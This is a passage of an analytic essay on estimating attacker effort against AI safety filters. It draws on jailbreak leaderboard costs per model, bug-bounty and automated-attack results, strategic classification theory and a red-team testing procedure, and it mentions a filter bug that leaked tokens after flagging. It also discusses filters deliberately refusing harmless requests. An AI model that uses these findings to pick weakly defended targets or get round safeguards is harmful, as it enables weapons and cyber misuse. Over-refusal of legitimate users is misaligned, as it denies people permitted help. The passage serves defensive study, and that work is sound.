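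In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measure attackers' effort in dollars. In July 2026 they tested four leading models on weapons and cyberattack requests, using 1,000 random combinations of 67 known techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester. They dropped the weaker combinations in two screening rounds and ran the rest on 72 requests in each field. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a field.

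| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 chosen | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All the costs are for an attacker who already has the testers' software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would spend.

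The tester's experience made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the chosen combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a ratio of about 12. On Gemini, the ratio was about 26. Anyone modeling $c(a,x)$ should therefore specify whose effort it describes.

The counts for the weaker models may be too low. When Timm and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with human judgments of 600 attempts, it counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the successes. If it missed successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fall below the cutoff.

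Developers also publish attack results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. SC World reports that a public bounty for Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. These produced two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks but no universal one. In a separate test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to obtain help with a cyberattack and could go back whenever the model blocked it. It succeeded on 5.4% of tasks against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8, though most of the tasks were simple. Because these rates are for a single level of effort, results at 50, 100 and 200 turns are also needed to show how quickly the success rate rises with effort.

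Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, says that the company has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of its scale. Less severe jailbreaks may still exist. The card also says that the filters deliberately block some harmless requests to leave a safety margin. In the optimization model, this means accepting more overhead to increase the effort an attack requires.

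### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their test and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

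The same contrast appears with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it either, although Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The tests used different safeguards and requests, so these cases do not isolate the effect of adaptation, but they show that passing a fixed test is weak evidence that an attack is beyond an attacker's resources.

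Failing such a test is much stronger evidence than passing it. A jailbreak found for $58 proves that someone with the right software can find one at that price, whereas a $14,000 search that finds nothing shows only that this method of searching is expensive.

### When the defender misjudges the response

Strategic classification studies how people respond to a rule that sorts them, and what happens when the rule-maker misjudges their costs of responding. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more to the Contestant than rejection, so a Contestant who would be rejected changes their features if they can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The Jury wants to judge people correctly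 by their original features.

One of their examples is a school that predicts children's success from the number of books at home. Suppose that children from homes with more than 100 books do well, and that a book costs 0.02. A family will buy up to 99 books to get its child accepted, so the school should require 200. Families with more than 100 books then buy enough to qualify, the others don't, and the school makes no mistakes. If books really cost 0.01, any family with at least one book can reach 200, and the school accepts nearly everyone. If they cost 0.04, families buy at most 49, and the school rejects good candidates from homes with 101 to 150 books.

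Overestimating how far people will go is therefore not always safe. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) point out in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that some people change their features to correct a mistaken rejection, which helps the rule-maker. Likewise, a filter designed for attackers who rephrase a request hundreds of times may wrongly refuse a harmless user who rephrases once.

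Hardt and colleagues give a fast learning method that comes close to the best possible accuracy when costs are separable, meaning that the cost of a change depends only on the difference between a value assigned to the new features and a value assigned to the old ones. For general costs, even approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a local optimum in strategic classification, a rule that no small change improves, is also intractable unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

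Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, with a cost function based roughly on the revenue spammers lose by changing their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even when the cost function was substantially wrong and the spammers changed little. This is encouraging for a modeller with rough estimates, but the result comes from one dataset, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that no general guarantee is possible.

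They consider classifiers that add up weighted features, and cost functions that depend on how far a person moves in each direction. For any two such cost functions that weight the directions differently, however slightly, there is a population for which each has a perfect classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under one is no better than a coin toss under the other.

That population is an artificial worst case, so they also analyse an ordinary one. Two equally large groups have normally distributed features with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their centres lie at a distance $m$ on either side of the origin. Let $\epsilon$ be the error in the predicted distance that people can move towards acceptance. The wrong cost then raises the classifier's error rate by

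$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) - \frac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{m+\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If $m = 2\sigma$, a classifier built for the right cost is wrong 2.3% of the time. With $\epsilon = \sigma$ the error rate is 8%, and with $\epsilon = 2\sigma$ it is 25%.

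A small error in the estimated cost can produce a large $\epsilon$ because the distance people can move is their budget divided by the cost per unit. Suppose a family has a budget of 2 and books are priced at 0.01 each. A defender who estimates the price at 0.02 will expect the family to buy at most 100 books, when it can buy 200. The same error makes almost no difference if the true price is 1.01 and the estimate is 1.02. A defender should therefore estimate the costs of the easiest ways round a safeguard most carefully.

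Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is to choose a set $C$ of plausible costs and minimize the worst loss over it:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \max_{c \in C}\ R^c(\beta).$$

Here $\beta$ is the classifier and $R^c(\beta)$ is its expected loss when people respond according to cost $c$. The distribution of features depends on both the cost and the classifier, so this is a distributionally robust problem with a decision-dependent ambiguity set. The paper adds a penalty that makes the problem convex in $\beta$, and gives algorithms whose distance from the best worst-case loss shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The protection holds only if $C$ contains the true cost.

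The same approach works in the filter example. If P could take from 90 to 200 hours against two filters, the worst-case totals at a budget of 100 hours are 13 with two filters, 11 with one and 10 with none, so the defender should install none. If the range is 110 to 300 hours, two filters are best, with a worst-case total of 9. If the defender uses average totals and a share $p$ of attackers could carry out P within 100 hours, the total with two filters is $9 + 4p$, which is below the total of 10 with none when $p$ is below 25%.

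### A procedure for testing the model

A model of attackers has to predict what they will do against a defence that nobody has used yet, so the test should ask it to do exactly that:

1. Before any testing, define the attack types, the unit of effort and what counts as a success.
2. Measure the effort under some of the defences, including the hours of testers who fail, and fit $c(a,x)$ to the results.
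3. Write down a prediction, with a range, for a defence left out of the fitting.
4. Recruit fresh testers, tell them which safeguards are in place, and let them adapt for at least as long as the assumed budget.
5. Compare their effort, methods and choice of targets with the prediction.

The testers should be new because people who attacked the earlier defences may already know a way through or may keep trying methods that no longer work. The testers should also know the safeguards because the model assumes that attackers do.

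Suppose that P takes 1 hour with no filter, 40 hours with only the first filter and 5 hours with only the second. If each filter multiplies the effort by a fixed factor, P should take 1 × 40 × 5 = 200 hours against both. New testers then take only 90 hours against both, which testing each filter separately could not have revealed. The second filter therefore multiplies the effort by only 2.25 once the first is in place, presumably because the two filters miss some of the same attacks.

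Each tester also needs enough time. To decide whether $p$ is below 25%, the defender needs testers who resemble the likely attackers and who each spend 100 hours on P. If 11 such testers all fail, the defender can be 95% confident that $p$ is below 25%. That takes 1,100 hours, about as many as the Fable 5 bounty. Spreading those hours over 100 people would not show whether $p$ is below 25%, because each person would spend only 11 hours on P.

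### Signs that the model is wrong

The clearest sign that the model is wrong is a successful attack outside $U(x)$, that is, one that should take more effort than the attacker can spend. One such success may be luck if effort varies randomly, but several mean that the effort estimates are too high or that an attack type is missing. Sharma and colleagues found a missing type when they traced a participant's apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the filter had flagged an answer. A model that included only ways of fooling the filter would have omitted this attack, however accurate its effort estimates.

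Another sign is that the same defence takes less effort to break over time. Attackers learn, share methods and get better tools. If an estimate of 200 hours halves every six months, it reaches the 100-hour budget in half a year. Published figures rarely separate this effect from changes in the defence. Sharma and colleagues' testers found no universal jailbreak, and later testers found four in a related system after an average of 27 hours each, but the filters were different. To measure the trend, a developer could keep one old defence unchanged and have new testers of similar skill attack it every few months.

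Harm can also move to a channel that the model leaves out. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that if one AI model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try others. If a $58 jailbreak of another model provides the same help, raising the cost of jailbreaking the better-defended model from $14,000 to $28,000 prevents no harm, even though successful attacks on that model become rarer. The UK AI Security Institute notes that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can still delay misuse of abilities that other systems lack, which gives society time to prepare. A developer has to check what other available models can do to tell these cases apart, because it can learn from its own logs only that the attacker has left.
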